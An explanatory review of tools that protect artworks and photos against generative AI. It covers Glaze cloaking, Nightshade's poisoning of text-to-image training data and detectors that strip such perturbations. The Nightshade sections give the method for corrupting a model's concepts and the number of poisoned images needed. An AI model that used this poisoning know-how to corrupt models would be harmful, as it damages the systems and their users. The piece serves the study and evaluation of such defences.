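Glaze 2.0 came out after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study. They tried it on one cartoon artist's work and found that its perturbations were more visible but protected no better against the most effective processing.

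Glaze's developers confirmed in an online reply that this processing had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Their main objection was that it damages the art, because a generator that replaces the cloaked detail with its own guesses also discards detail that belongs to the artist's style. They found the loss most serious for faces, textured work and high-contrast work. Smooth styles with clear, flat colours lose less detail, so cartoons and anime are more vulnerable, especially since generators can already reproduce those styles well. The developers had first tested their own reconstruction of the method. After receiving Hönig and colleagues' code, they added that it produced better pictures than their reconstruction had.

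They disagreed more fundamentally about whether an imperfect tool is worth releasing. The developers argued that virus scanners and spam filters are useful although attackers regularly get past them, and that artists understand they will have to update Glaze and cloak their pictures again. But unlike a better spam filter, which protects the same mailbox from the next message, a better cloak does nothing for copies that strangers have already saved. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had pointed out this limitation for faces, and Hönig and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the face recognition study, made the same point about art.

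Version 2.1, released in response, contains what the developers called short-term tweaks against the new method. They said that it protects better than earlier versions and showed example pictures, but gave no success rates. They also planned a stronger update. In November 2026, the program's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2 for Windows and described it only as supporting newer Nvidia graphics cards. The page mentioned no change to the protection after version 2.1.

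Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025), in *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, independently tested Glaze 2.1. They cloaked 20 works each by Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha at the highest strength and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth. Ninety people, who were not required to have expertise in art, selected the imitations that best represented each artist's style.

| Works used for fine-tuning | Imitations selected |
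|---|---|
| Unprotected | 57.4% |
| Glazed | 26.5% |
| Glazed, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% |
| Glazed, then reduced in size | 42.8% |
| Glazed, then compressed as JPEG | 45.5% |

Glaze cut the selection rate by more than half, but ordinary processing, much of it the kind that websites apply to uploads, reversed between 38% and 61% of that drop. For Van Gogh, participants selected imitations of the compressed Glazed works more often (68.5%) than imitations of the unprotected ones (54.4%). Chance probably explains part of that result, since the study used only three pictures per artist and condition.

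Nasyrov and colleagues also generated up to 25 pictures per prompt when a model's results were inconsistent, and chose the best three by hand. A real imitator would do the same, but the figures therefore describe an imitator's best results and may understate how much Glaze spoils a typical one. Their results for four artists don't fit the developers' account of which styles are exposed. Textured, high-contrast styles lost more protection than detailed line drawing, although the processing was different and four artists are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

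### Work that is already online

Most artists who start using Glaze already have years of unprotected pictures online. Shan and colleagues' figure of 87.2% with only a quarter of the works cloaked suggests that Glaze can still work for them. In their survey, more than 40% of artists with work online expected to add over a quarter of their existing total each year. An artist with 100 works online who adds 25 cloaked ones in a year will have cloaked 25 of 125, or 20%.

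Protection against a generator could plausibly fail with fewer clean pictures than protection against a face recogniser, or with many more, depending on how the generator learns. The recogniser in the two-feature example needs just one clean photo because it looks only for the closest match. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to all the pictures together, so the cloaked ones still pull the result towards the wrong style. The evidence on how strongly they do so is mixed.

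More recent figures come from *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, which presented a different tool, WaveGuard, in May 2026. WaveGuard protects pictures made by a company's generator. In this test, the pictures were in the styles of well-known painters, and an imitator trained another model on them. The imitator always had ten pictures per painter, some clean and some protected. The table gives two automatic scores for the imitations. Style similarity is higher for closer imitations, and ArtFID, a variant of FID for artworks, is higher for poorer ones.

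| Clean pictures out of ten | Style similarity | ArtFID |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.844 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 0.816 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 24.3 |
| 0 | 0.663 | 26.7 |

Protecting five of the ten pictures lowered style similarity as much as protecting all ten, but achieved only about 70% of the full effect on ArtFID. Protecting two achieved just 15% of the full effect on similarity and 11% on ArtFID, a much less encouraging result than Glaze's 87.2% with a similar share of protected works. WaveGuard uses a different target, and these scores don't measure the same thing as artists' ratings, so the gap can't show which tool works better on mixtures of protected and unprotected works. It does make it risky to assume that cloaking a fifth of a portfolio will protect the rest.

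Both tests also assume that the imitator uses whatever mixture is available. An imitator who needs only about 20 pictures can choose them, most easily by date, because no work copied before March 2023 can have a Glaze cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had described the same strategy for face recognition. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that established artists are vulnerable to it, since their styles have settled and strangers have already downloaded many of their works. Artists whose styles are still changing have more to gain from Glaze. More than 81% of the artists surveyed said that their style had changed over their career, and half of that group were less worried about someone copying their old style.

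## Nightshade and the poisoning of training data

Glaze protects the style of the artist who uses it. The same University of Chicago laboratory also makes Nightshade, a free program meant to damage models that developers train on scraped pictures without permission. If enough people post pictures of dogs treated with Nightshade, a model trained on them should learn the wrong meaning of "dog" and produce, say, cats when a user asks for a dog. Any benefit to artists is indirect, because it depends on developers deciding that scraping has become too risky and paying for pictures instead.

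Older forms of data poisoning typically had to corrupt nearly 20% of a training set, or nearly 200 million pictures in a set of a billion. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that the number of poisoned pictures needed to spoil one concept depends on how many pictures teach the model that concept, not on the size of the whole set.

### How few pictures teach one concept

In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the concepts were each named in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000. When captions on closely related subjects were also counted, that upper limit rose to 0.2%, or 1.2 million.

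Nightshade first tests how well plain mislabelling, such as giving a picture of a cat a caption about a dog, can poison a model simply because each concept has few training pictures. The experiment used a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures and targeted 121 concepts, which had an average of 2,260 related clean pictures each. With 500 mislabelled pictures per concept, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to CLIP, used as a classifier, and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, the figures were 92% and 98%.

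The mislabelled pictures influenced the model out of proportion to their number. They made up 500 of the 2,760 pictures for a concept, so a model that simply reproduced the mixture would draw the wrong thing 18% of the time. One likely reason for their greater influence is that many of the 2,260 clean pictures were only loosely related to the concept, while every mislabelled one directly targeted it.

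The other experiments used three pretrained models: Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF. These had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures. Shan and colleagues trained them further on a mixture of clean and mislabelled pictures, and 750 mislabelled ones were enough for a success rate of 85%. The number of clean pictures in this mixture is 100,000 in the paper's main text but 50,000 in its appendix.

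That design makes the small numbers less surprising. If 986,000 of 600 million pictures relate to a concept, a random 100,000 contain about 164 of them. The 750 mislabelled pictures therefore outnumbered the clean ones by more than four to one during the further training. The model's earlier training evidently reduced their effect only a little.

### Making each picture count

Mislabelled pictures are easy to spot, because anyone can see that the caption is wrong. Nightshade keeps the caption true and changes the picture's features instead. To poison "dog" with "cat", the method works as follows:

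1. It selects pictures of dogs whose captions are strongly about dogs, according to the text encoder of a generator.
2. It has the generator produce pictures of cats from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat".
3. It pairs each dog picture with one of the cats and searches for a small perturbation that gives the dog the cat's features.

If x is the dog picture, a the generated cat and F the surrogate's feature extractor, the search is

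minimise the distance between F(x + δ) and F(a), with LPIPS(x, x + δ) ≤ p

Glaze runs almost the same search, but its target is a restyled copy of the artwork, while Nightshade's target shows a different subject, such as a cat when the original shows a dog. A person still sees a dog with an accurate caption, but a model that extracts features as the surrogate does will extract features close to those of a cat from an image labelled "dog".

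The choice of captions and cat pictures reduces the number of poisoned pictures needed. Scraped photographs of cats show different breeds, poses and backgrounds, and their influences on the model partly conflict. Cat pictures generated from one plain prompt are much more alike. Suppose each poisoned picture pushes the model by 1 in the intended direction and by a random amount, typically 5, in some irrelevant direction. Fifty pictures then push it by 50 in the intended direction and by about 35 (5 × √50) at random. If the random push is only 1 per picture, the random total falls to about 7, while the intended total is still 50.

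Across the four models, the success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 Nightshade pictures and more than 84% with 200. Plain mislabelling had required 750 pictures to reach a similar rate on the finished models. Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures gave complete control over SDXL's output for a prompt.

These counts don't apply to a company that trains a new model on the whole web. When Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. That would be 4,800 for a concept with 240,000 clean pictures and 24,000 for one with 1.2 million. A large group of artists could produce that many, but they would have to agree on the concept and on the decoy. Shan and colleagues expected some coordination, and suggested that Disney might treat its own pictures of Cinderella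 while agreeing with other companies on a decoy for "mermaid".

There is separate evidence that a very small share of poisoned data can affect a model trained at full scale. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, 1,000 of which (0.00025%) had been replaced. The poisoners couldn't write the captions, so they replaced pictures whose existing captions suited their purpose. In 60% of cases, the trained model gave one particular picture the wrong label they wanted. However, misleading a classifier about a single picture is a much smaller task than changing what a generator draws for every request for a dog, and the replacements didn't have to look like the originals.

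### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Poisoning the word "dog" also damages a model's output for words with similar meanings, such as "puppy" and "wolf", so a developer can't repair the model just by blocking "dog". Shan and colleagues grouped 2,000 concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's feature space. The table gives the attack's success rate for each group, as judged by CLIP.

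| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The denoiser receives similar words as similar lists of numbers, so training it on one word also changes its response to related ones. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy illustrator, but did not affect the response to a prompt for a chair. For most of the 2,000 concepts, the poison made no visible difference.

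That changed when Shan and colleagues poisoned many concepts in the same model. They measured the FID of SDXL's output on general prompts, including ones that named no poisoned concept. It was 15.0 without poisoning, 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts, 39.6 with 250 and 47.4 with 500. A generator from 2017 scored 35.5 and random noise 49.4, so by this measure SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts was only slightly better than noise.

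This result is the most dramatic in the study and the hardest to apply to real training. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures, which is 20% of a training set that also contains 100,000 clean ones. Older poisoning methods needed the same share. The experiment shows that damage to separate concepts adds up to general damage, but not that a tiny share of poisoned data can ruin a whole model.

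### Transfer through training

Nightshade's images reach the model only during training. Users later type a prompt and supply no image, so the effect has to persist in the model's weights. A perturbation against an image editor or an AI assistant instead has to change how an already trained model processes the perturbed image.

For the poison to work on a new model, that model must extract roughly the same wrong features from the picture as the surrogate did, which is the kind of transfer that CLIP-based attacks on assistants rely on. Its denoiser must then learn from those features. If a latent looks like a cat and its caption mentions a dog, the denoiser lowers its training loss by learning to produce cat-like latents for "dog". The poisoner doesn't need to know the denoiser's final weights, or even its design, as long as the denoiser learns well. Peng and colleagues' experiment with distorted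 latents suggests that it does.

Poisoning also tolerates partial failure better than cloaking does. An owner whose cloak fails on a single photo has no second chance, but if only half of a set of poisoned pictures transfer, the poisoner can post twice as many. The features the pictures share add up over training, while their individual differences tend to cancel. But clean pictures dilute the poison, and the developer can inspect every picture before training starts.

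Shan and colleagues tested transfer by using each of their four models in turn as the surrogate and training each of the other three on 200 of the resulting pictures per concept. The success rate fell when the models differed but stayed at about 72% or higher in every pairing. Pictures computed on SDXL transferred best, which Shan and colleagues attribute to its being the stronger model, with features that generalise better.

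These rates are hard to reconcile with later work on cloaks. Three protections had no effect on SDXL, and Xue and Chen could barely disrupt DeepFloyd IF, which has no encoder. If Nightshade worked only by distorting latents, a model that learns directly from pixels should still learn what dogs look like from poisoned pictures of dogs.

One possible explanation is that some of the decoy is present in the pixels. Nightshade allows an LPIPS of 0.07, more than the 0.05 that most artists accepted in the Glaze survey, and the successful attacks on assistants also tended to leave traces of the decoy in the picture. Any model could learn from such traces. Invisible natural patterns that many networks use, like those Ilyas and colleagues described, could have the same effect. It may also matter that DeepFloyd IF was trained on the poisoned pictures here, whereas Xue and Chen kept its weights fixed.

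### What makes the poison easy to find

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, their own method. Some flagged pictures with unusually high training loss and others flagged pictures that matched their captions poorly, but the researchers judged these filters to be of limited use. Both are general signs of bad data, and a developer can do better by learning what Nightshade's perturbations look like, since anyone can download the program, run it on clean pictures and compare the results with the originals.

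Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report in *LightShed* that their detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed 100% of clean ones. They also report that it removes the perturbations effectively and that a single model can recognise pictures protected by different tools, including Glaze, although the 99.98% rate applies only to Nightshade. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, also announced that removal was successful but gave no rate, so the evidence for detection is more precise than the evidence that a cleaned picture is harmless in training.

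The perturbations vary from picture to picture, but, as Foerster told Fast Company Middle East, "it's still the same process that is applied". LightShed is a network that suppresses the content of a picture and estimates the perturbation in it. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that it then decides by the entropy of this estimate, a measure of how varied its values are:

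H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of positions with each value. If every position has the same value, that value's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If the positions are spread evenly over 16 values, it is 4 bits. The estimate for a clean picture should be nearly blank, so LightShed flags pictures whose estimate has a high enough entropy.

This only works if a network can estimate the perturbation from the picture alone, which requires the perturbation to have some regularity. Pure random noise has none, so one part of it doesn't help to predict another. Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade are far more orderly and follow the content of the picture. In a frequency analysis, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine patterns, the perturbations strengthened or weakened patterns along the picture's own main directions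 instead of adding energy evenly.

They also ran nine pictures through LightShed in four versions: clean, Glazed, treated with Nightshade, and treated with Nightshade and then Glaze. In the detector's internal representations, the four versions of each picture stayed close together, so the tools hadn't changed what the picture appeared to show. But within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were separate, and the Glazed version lay near the one with both treatments. A few channels in the detector's middle layers reacted most strongly to the perturbations, and the same channels reacted across pictures and styles.

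Applying both Glaze and Nightshade made the perturbation easier to detect, which matters to artists who combine them for better protection. Nine pictures are too few to establish general detection rates, though, and Martin and colleagues contradict themselves about which tool leaves the stronger trace. They name Nightshade in the text but Glaze and the combination in a figure caption.

The regularity may be hard to avoid, because a perturbation that transfers has to exploit patterns that many encoders respond to, and a detector can learn those patterns too. Earlier poisons against classifiers had a similar weakness. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) showed that the poisons' frequency patterns depended strongly on the surrogate, and that simple image compression made 12 such methods much less effective.

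### Does Nightshade make scraping more expensive?

Nightshade's developers say the tool imposes "a small incremental price on each piece of data" used without permission, according to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024). If that price is high enough, licensing becomes the cheaper option. The developers have never said that Nightshade would stop AI companies from training models. Project leader Ben Zhao compared it to putting hot sauce in a lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The same article quotes the technology site Mashable's argument that the damage would be extremely hard for a company to fix, since it would have to identify and remove each poisoned picture individually.

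A detector does exactly that automatically, and its cost hardly depends on how many pictures are poisoned. Suppose a licence costs L per picture, an undetected poisoned picture does damage worth D, and a filter misses a share m of the poisoned pictures. Leaving aside the cost of the filter, scraping a poisoned picture is more expensive than licensing it only if

m × D > L

At LightShed's detection rate, the share of poisoned pictures missed, m, is 0.0002, so the damage would have to be worth more than 5,000 times the licence fee. Filtering at that rate also defeats the poison by removing nearly all of it, since artists would have to post 500,000 poisoned pictures to get 100 past the filter.

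The calculation changes for a new version of Nightshade that existing detectors weren't trained to recognize. If the filter missed half of the poisoned pictures, the damage would only have to exceed twice the fee. Nightshade's developers could therefore restore some of the cost of scraping by changing the perturbations regularly, which would force companies to retrain their detectors each time. But retraining requires only the new program and some clean pictures, and, as with Glaze, pictures already copied keep the old perturbation. Companies that scraped early can also wait to filter until just before training.

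LightShed's project page offers the code only on request and for research. That is a small obstacle to a company with its own machine-learning staff, and a developer may not need a special detector. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reports that ordinary image generators removed a wide range of protective perturbations in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, and outperformed specialised methods. Redrawing every picture in a huge collection would take more computation than running a detector over it, but a developer could redraw only the suspicious ones.

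Detection can still serve the artist's purpose, because a developer who finds a Nightshade picture and discards it has stopped using it, which is what many artists wanted. Nightshade would then act as an opt-out notice that scrapers have a reason to respect. They lose that reason if they can remove the perturbation cheaply and reliably and keep the picture. The missing removal rate for LightShed is therefore as important to the argument from cost as its detection rate.

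Poisoners may also be able to get false captions into the training data without writing them. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes attacks that do this by targeting the models developers use to caption pictures automatically. It also notes that existing poisoning attacks on image generators mostly target further training, not the first training run. The evidence for Nightshade is likewise strongest for further training.

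### No public evidence from released models

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator. The University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million in June 2025, but downloads don't show how many treated pictures people posted, how many of those a company scraped, or how many passed its filters. Damage also might not become public. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and a company that noticed during testing that its model produced cats for the prompt "dog" could go back to an earlier version without telling anyone.

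Nightshade could still have influenced decisions about which pictures to scrape or license, but outsiders could not see that either. In November 2026, Glaze's home page still linked to Nightshade, and its news items did not mention LightShed.

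## Protected photos given to image-to-video generators

An image-to-video generator turns one picture and a text prompt into a short clip that starts from the picture. Given a stranger's photo, it can show that person doing something they never did. As with image editing, a protective perturbation has to spoil the clip while the generator is making it.

Two 2026 studies disagree about whether protection works on generators other than the surrogate. A benchmark of five protections found that most changed the clips no more than chance does. The study that introduced Anti-I2V, another protection, reported that it worked on three generators it was not computed on.

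### How the picture reaches the later frames

Most current image-to-video generators are latent diffusion models. The denoiser removes noise from the latents of all the frames together, using the starting picture and the prompt at every step. The frames share information through attention. Each position in the video has a list of numbers called a query, q, and another called a key, k. Position i draws on position j with the weight

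exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / the sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ/√d) over all positions m

where d is the length of the lists. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *I2V-DETACH*, measured these weights in three open generators. The later frames gave 8.7% of their attention to the starting picture in CogVideoX, 8.3% in LTX-Video and 23.7% in Open-Sora 1.2. The denoiser can consult the picture again at each step, which helps to explain why a clip can look damaged and still show a recognisable person.

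A perturbation can act in three places. PhotoGuard and Mist, which were made for image generators, distort the first, the encoder's latent. The second is the path that carries information about the picture's content to the denoiser. *Immune2V* (2026) describes this path as a semantic stream that runs beside the one for space and time. VGMShield, an earlier protection, disturbs the networks that prepare the picture for the denoiser. The third is the attention between frames. I2VGuard, by Gui, Guo and colleagues (2025), attacks this attention as well as the latent and the denoising, which makes the frames inconsistent with one another.

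### Five protections and a noise floor

*IP-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), later revised as IPV-Bench, compared protections on video generators. The revised version uses 500 pictures, 100 each of faces, artworks, natural scenes, objects and animals, with prompts for movement. It tests five protections at a budget of 16/255 on three open generators, Wan2.2, SkyReels-V2 and Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), and on Seedance 1.5 Pro, a commercial service whose weights are secret.

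The main measure is the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, which compares two sets of clips much as FID compares two sets of pictures. If a single feature has averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two sets, the distance is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Two sets of unprotected clips also differ, because the generator starts from random noise. Suppose there are 400 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and two independent samples of 500 clips each. The difference between the two averages of one feature then has a variance of 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004, so the 400 squared differences add up to about 1.6. With 100 clips in each sample, they would add up to about 8.

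Li and colleagues call the distance between two samples of unprotected clips the noise floor. A protection has a measurable effect only if the distance between protected and unprotected clips exceeds this floor. The distance did so in only four of the 20 pairings of a protection with a generator, by factors of 1.1 to 1.6, and in none of the pairings with Seedance.

Random noise within the same budget also exceeded the floor on two of the generators. Exceeding the floor therefore shows only that a generator reacted to the altered picture, which any alteration might cause. The comparison with noise is slightly unfair to the protections, because noise spread evenly between −16 and +16 steps has a typical size of 16/√3, or 9.2 steps, and only Mist changed the pictures by more. The table gives the typical change, calculated from each protection's average PSNR, and the percentage drop in an automatic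 score for the clips' image quality.

| Protection | Typical change, out of 255 | Wan | SkyReels | SVD | Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 11.2 | 20.6% | 7.1% | 20.0% | 4.5% |
| VGMShield | 6.6 | 9.7% | 4.7% | 10.2% | 0.9% |
| PhotoGuard | 6.5 | 7.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| EditShield | 4.9 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| I2VGuard | 4.5 | 7.8% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 2.9% |

(EditShield, like PhotoGuard, is an encoder attack made for image editing.)

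Clips made from protected pictures looked worse, at least on the open generators, and generally more so when the protection had changed the picture more. Their motion stayed about as smooth as before, with a smoothness score that never fell by more than 1.5%. The match between clip and prompt fell by less than 2% on average for every protection and type of picture.

I2VGuard had the oddest result, missing the floor on SVD, the generator it was designed on, but passing it on Wan. It also lowered a score for visual appeal by 19.9% on Wan, compared with 4.4% on SVD. If the perturbation exploited something specific to SVD, the effect should be larger on SVD. Wan may be more sensitive to altered pictures, or the benchmark's I2VGuard may differ from the original. Gui and colleagues' code is not public, so Li and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper for their first version. The perturbations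 in that version were about three times as large as in the revised one, though both nominally used the same method.

The first version, which had no common budget, concluded from falling quality scores that Mist and PhotoGuard transferred remarkably well from pictures to video. The revised version concludes that current protections are weak and don't transfer between generators. The set of generators and the budgets also changed between versions, but a reader who saw only the quality scores in the table above could still reach the first version's conclusion.

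Compression weakened the few effects that remained. Li and colleagues write that it undermined all three effects they discuss, although by their own figures I2VGuard on Wan stayed above the floor. Gui and colleagues had also reported, in the supplement to *I2VGuard* (2025), that their protection still disrupted motion after fairly strong JPEG compression. I2VGuard on Wan is therefore the benchmark's best case for a protection that survives an ordinary upload, but it is only one pairing of a protection with a generator.

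### What Anti-I2V reports

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, published in March, set out to protect photos of people. Their search changes a picture's colour channels and its coarse patterns instead of adjusting each red, green and blue value directly, and then limits the result to 16/255. One part of the objective makes the features in the denoiser's last layers resemble those in its third layer, which contain little information about what the picture shows:

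minimise ‖h(late layer) − h(third layer)‖²

Another part pulls features in the encoder and the denoiser towards those of an unrelated picture. The search also raises the ordinary denoising error, as AdvDM does.

To test transfer, Vu and colleagues computed perturbations on CogVideoX and gave the protected photos to three other generators. Open-Sora and Wan have transformer denoisers, as CogVideoX does, while DynamiCrafter has a U-Net. The table shows a face recogniser's similarity scores between the face in the clip and the real person, so lower scores mean better protection.

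| Generator | Unprotected | VGMShield | Mist | Anti-I2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 0.598 | 0.566 | 0.547 | 0.467 |
| DynamiCrafter | 0.528 | 0.322 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.439 |

The unprotected scores for Open-Sora and DynamiCrafter come from the study's main experiment, so those two comparisons are approximate.

Anti-I2V also lowered an automatic score for video quality, from 0.782 to 0.588 on Open-Sora, from 0.794 to 0.491 on DynamiCrafter and from 0.899 to 0.623 on Wan. These drops are little evidence for Anti-I2V in particular, because on Wan VGMShield lowered the score to 0.624 and the other protections lowered it almost as much.

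The identity scores on Wan are more impressive. Anti-I2V lowered similarity by 35%, compared with about 6% each for VGMShield and Mist. Vu and colleagues had no random-noise comparison, but the older protections partly serve as one because they changed the photos by similar amounts (31.4 decibels for Mist, 33.2 for VGMShield and 32.2 for Anti-I2V). If any change of that size disrupted faces on Wan, Mist and VGMShield should have disrupted them too. On DynamiCrafter, Mist did slightly better than Anti-I2V, so the same reasoning counts against Anti-I2V there. That generator, which uses a U-Net, may lose the face under almost any perturbation.

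### How far the two studies really conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because most of the disagreement concerns one method that only one of them tested. The benchmark did not test Anti-I2V, and Vu and colleagues left out I2VGuard because they had no public code for it. The only protections that both studies tested were Mist and VGMShield, and both studies used the same version of Wan. Neither protection did much to hide a person's identity there, even though Vu and colleagues had computed both on CogVideoX, a more modern surrogate than these methods normally use.

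The choice of measure probably matters most for the rest. FVD is computed over a whole set of clips, without matching each clip to its source photo. If a protection made every clip of Alice show Beth and every clip of Beth show Alice, with equally good pictures and motion, both women would be protected. But the FVD would stay at the noise floor, because the protected and unprotected sets would have the same statistics. A face recogniser would detect the swap. A strange colour cast, on the other hand, might raise the FVD but leave the face recognisable. Identity is the better measure for someone worried about fake videos of themselves, but it is no use to a landscape photographer.

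Anti-I2V's result on Wan would probably exceed a noise floor. If similarity scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across photos, the average over 200 photos has a standard error of 0.2/√200, or about 0.014, and the measured drop was 0.233. The missing comparison with random noise is a more serious gap than the missing noise floor.

Clip length is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues present their clips, which last 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, as a harder test than the one-second, 25-frame clips in earlier work. Vu and colleagues used only the first four frames of each reference video to compute a perturbation, so its effect could conceivably fade later in a clip. But I2VGuard missed the floor even on the benchmark's SVD clips, which also had 25 frames and lasted three seconds only because they played at 8 frames per second.

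A test by Lee and colleagues gives another reason to doubt Anti-I2V's numbers, separate from the benchmark. They rebuilt Anti-I2V and I2VGuard with details from the developers and tested them at 8/255, half the usual budget. Twenty people rated how faithfully clips preserved the source picture, from 1 to 5. On CogVideoX, with full access to the model, Anti-I2V scored 4.33 and I2VGuard 4.13, so the raters thought most of the picture had survived. The smaller budget may explain part of this, and the raters judged the whole picture, so a subtly altered face might not have lowered the rating much. The ratings also covered only ten clips per method and generator. Still, if people barely notice the effect on the surrogate itself, there is little reason to expect much on other generators.

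### Protections the benchmark did not test

IPV-Bench left out Anti-I2V, Immune2V and *Vid-Freeze* (2025), which is designed to stop the picture from moving. Two more methods appeared in October and November 2026.

Lee and colleagues' I2V-DETACH reduces later frames' attention to the starting picture and increases their attention to one another. On CogVideoX, the picture's share of attention fell from 8.7% to 1.5%, and the raters gave the clips 1.46 for faithfulness. The effect was far larger than Anti-I2V's, but much of it disappeared when the perturbations were transferred to other models. The table shows the similarity between the source picture and the clip's frames, where 100 is a perfect match, for perturbations computed on CogVideoX.

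| Generator | Unprotected | Anti-I2V | I2VGuard | I2V-DETACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX (surrogate) | 89.2 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 65.5 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 87.3 | 82.3 | 81.0 | 79.1 |
| LTX-Video | 81.0 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 72.3 |

HARU, by Yajima, Chang and colleagues (2026), has the narrower aim of blocking actions that the owner has listed, such as undressing, while leaving harmless ones possible. With full access to Wan, it cut the share of clips that showed an unwanted action from 42% to 18%, while random noise of the same budget left it at 42%. This is the clearest evidence here that a perturbation can affect a video generator in a way that noise does not. In transfer tests with reworded prompts, perturbations computed on CogVideoX lowered the share on Wan from 40% to 31%, a difference of only four clips out of 45. With perturbations computed on Wan, the share on CogVideoX rose slightly,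 from 16% to 18%.

Apart from the benchmark's negative result on Seedance, the only result on a commercial generator comes from Lee and colleagues, who gave 30 protected pictures to Luma Ray 3.2. I2V-DETACH lowered similarity to the source from 83.6 to 78.6, and EditShield, which has no component aimed at video, lowered it to 79.9. Without a noise floor or a comparison with random noise, drops of this size could easily be Luma's ordinary response to a slightly noisy photo.

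## FLUX.2 and editors that copy from a reference picture

Like the newer video generators, image editors such as FLUX.2 use attention to draw on the source photo, so they can copy a person from it without fine-tuning. Two recent protections, DeContext and VETO, interfere with this attention directly. VETO's perturbations also work on other versions of FLUX.2, but protecting against an unrelated editor required computing the perturbation on both editors at once.

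### How the new picture gets its details

FLUX.2 encodes the photo as a latent and treats each small patch of the latent as a token, a list of numbers that the network updates from layer to layer. The instruction supplies more tokens, as does the latent of the new picture, which Grebe and colleagues call the canvas. The canvas starts as pure noise. At each denoising step, the transformer processes all three groups of tokens together, and its predictions for the canvas tokens determine how the canvas changes. The photo and the instruction stay the same throughout.

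SDEdit starts from a noisy copy of the photo, so some of the layout carries over. Here the canvas contains nothing of the photo at first, and whatever the instruction doesn't describe has to arrive through attention. As in the video generators, the match between token i's query and token j's key sets a weight Aᵢⱼ, and each token's weights add up to 1. Every token also has a third list of numbers, its value v, and token i receives

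Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + Aᵢ₃v₃ + …

A canvas token that is turning into an eye can give most of its attention weight to the eye in the photo, wherever that eye is, and so receive its details.

### Older cloaks on transformer-based generators

In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested how well perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 transfer to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which have transformer denoisers and different encoders. Their method blurs PhotoGuard's perturbation by different amounts in different parts of a picture, to make the perturbation's mix of fine and coarse patterns look more natural and be harder to remove. They also computed each protection directly on the two newer models. The table gives the FID of the edits at a budget of 16/255. A higher FID means more damage.

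| Protection | SD 3.5, computed on SD 1.4 | SD 3.5, computed on SD 3.5 | FLUX.1, computed on SD 1.4 | FLUX.1, computed on FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 98 | 116 | 72 | 83 |
| Faster AdvDM | 102 | 119 | 59 | 82 |
| Mist | 120 | 119 | 64 | 84 |
| PhotoGuard | 113 | 122 | 73 | 80 |
| BlurGuard | 118 | 125 | 74 | 85 |

Scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are between 84% and 101% of those for perturbations computed on the target, but this may not mean that the perturbations transfer well. Kim and colleagues purified every picture in seven ways and counted the result that was worst for the protection. Purification changes any picture, and they give no score for purified pictures without protection. The scores may be similar because purification left little of either perturbation.

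Their test on SimSwap, a face-swapping program, is easier to interpret. SimSwap is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator that produces a picture in one pass instead of by denoising. Kim and colleagues conclude that BlurGuard remains effective on SimSwap. However, the LPIPS distance between face swaps made with and without protection was only 0.03, the same as between the protected and original photos. SimSwap seems to have carried a small change through to its output without being disrupted.

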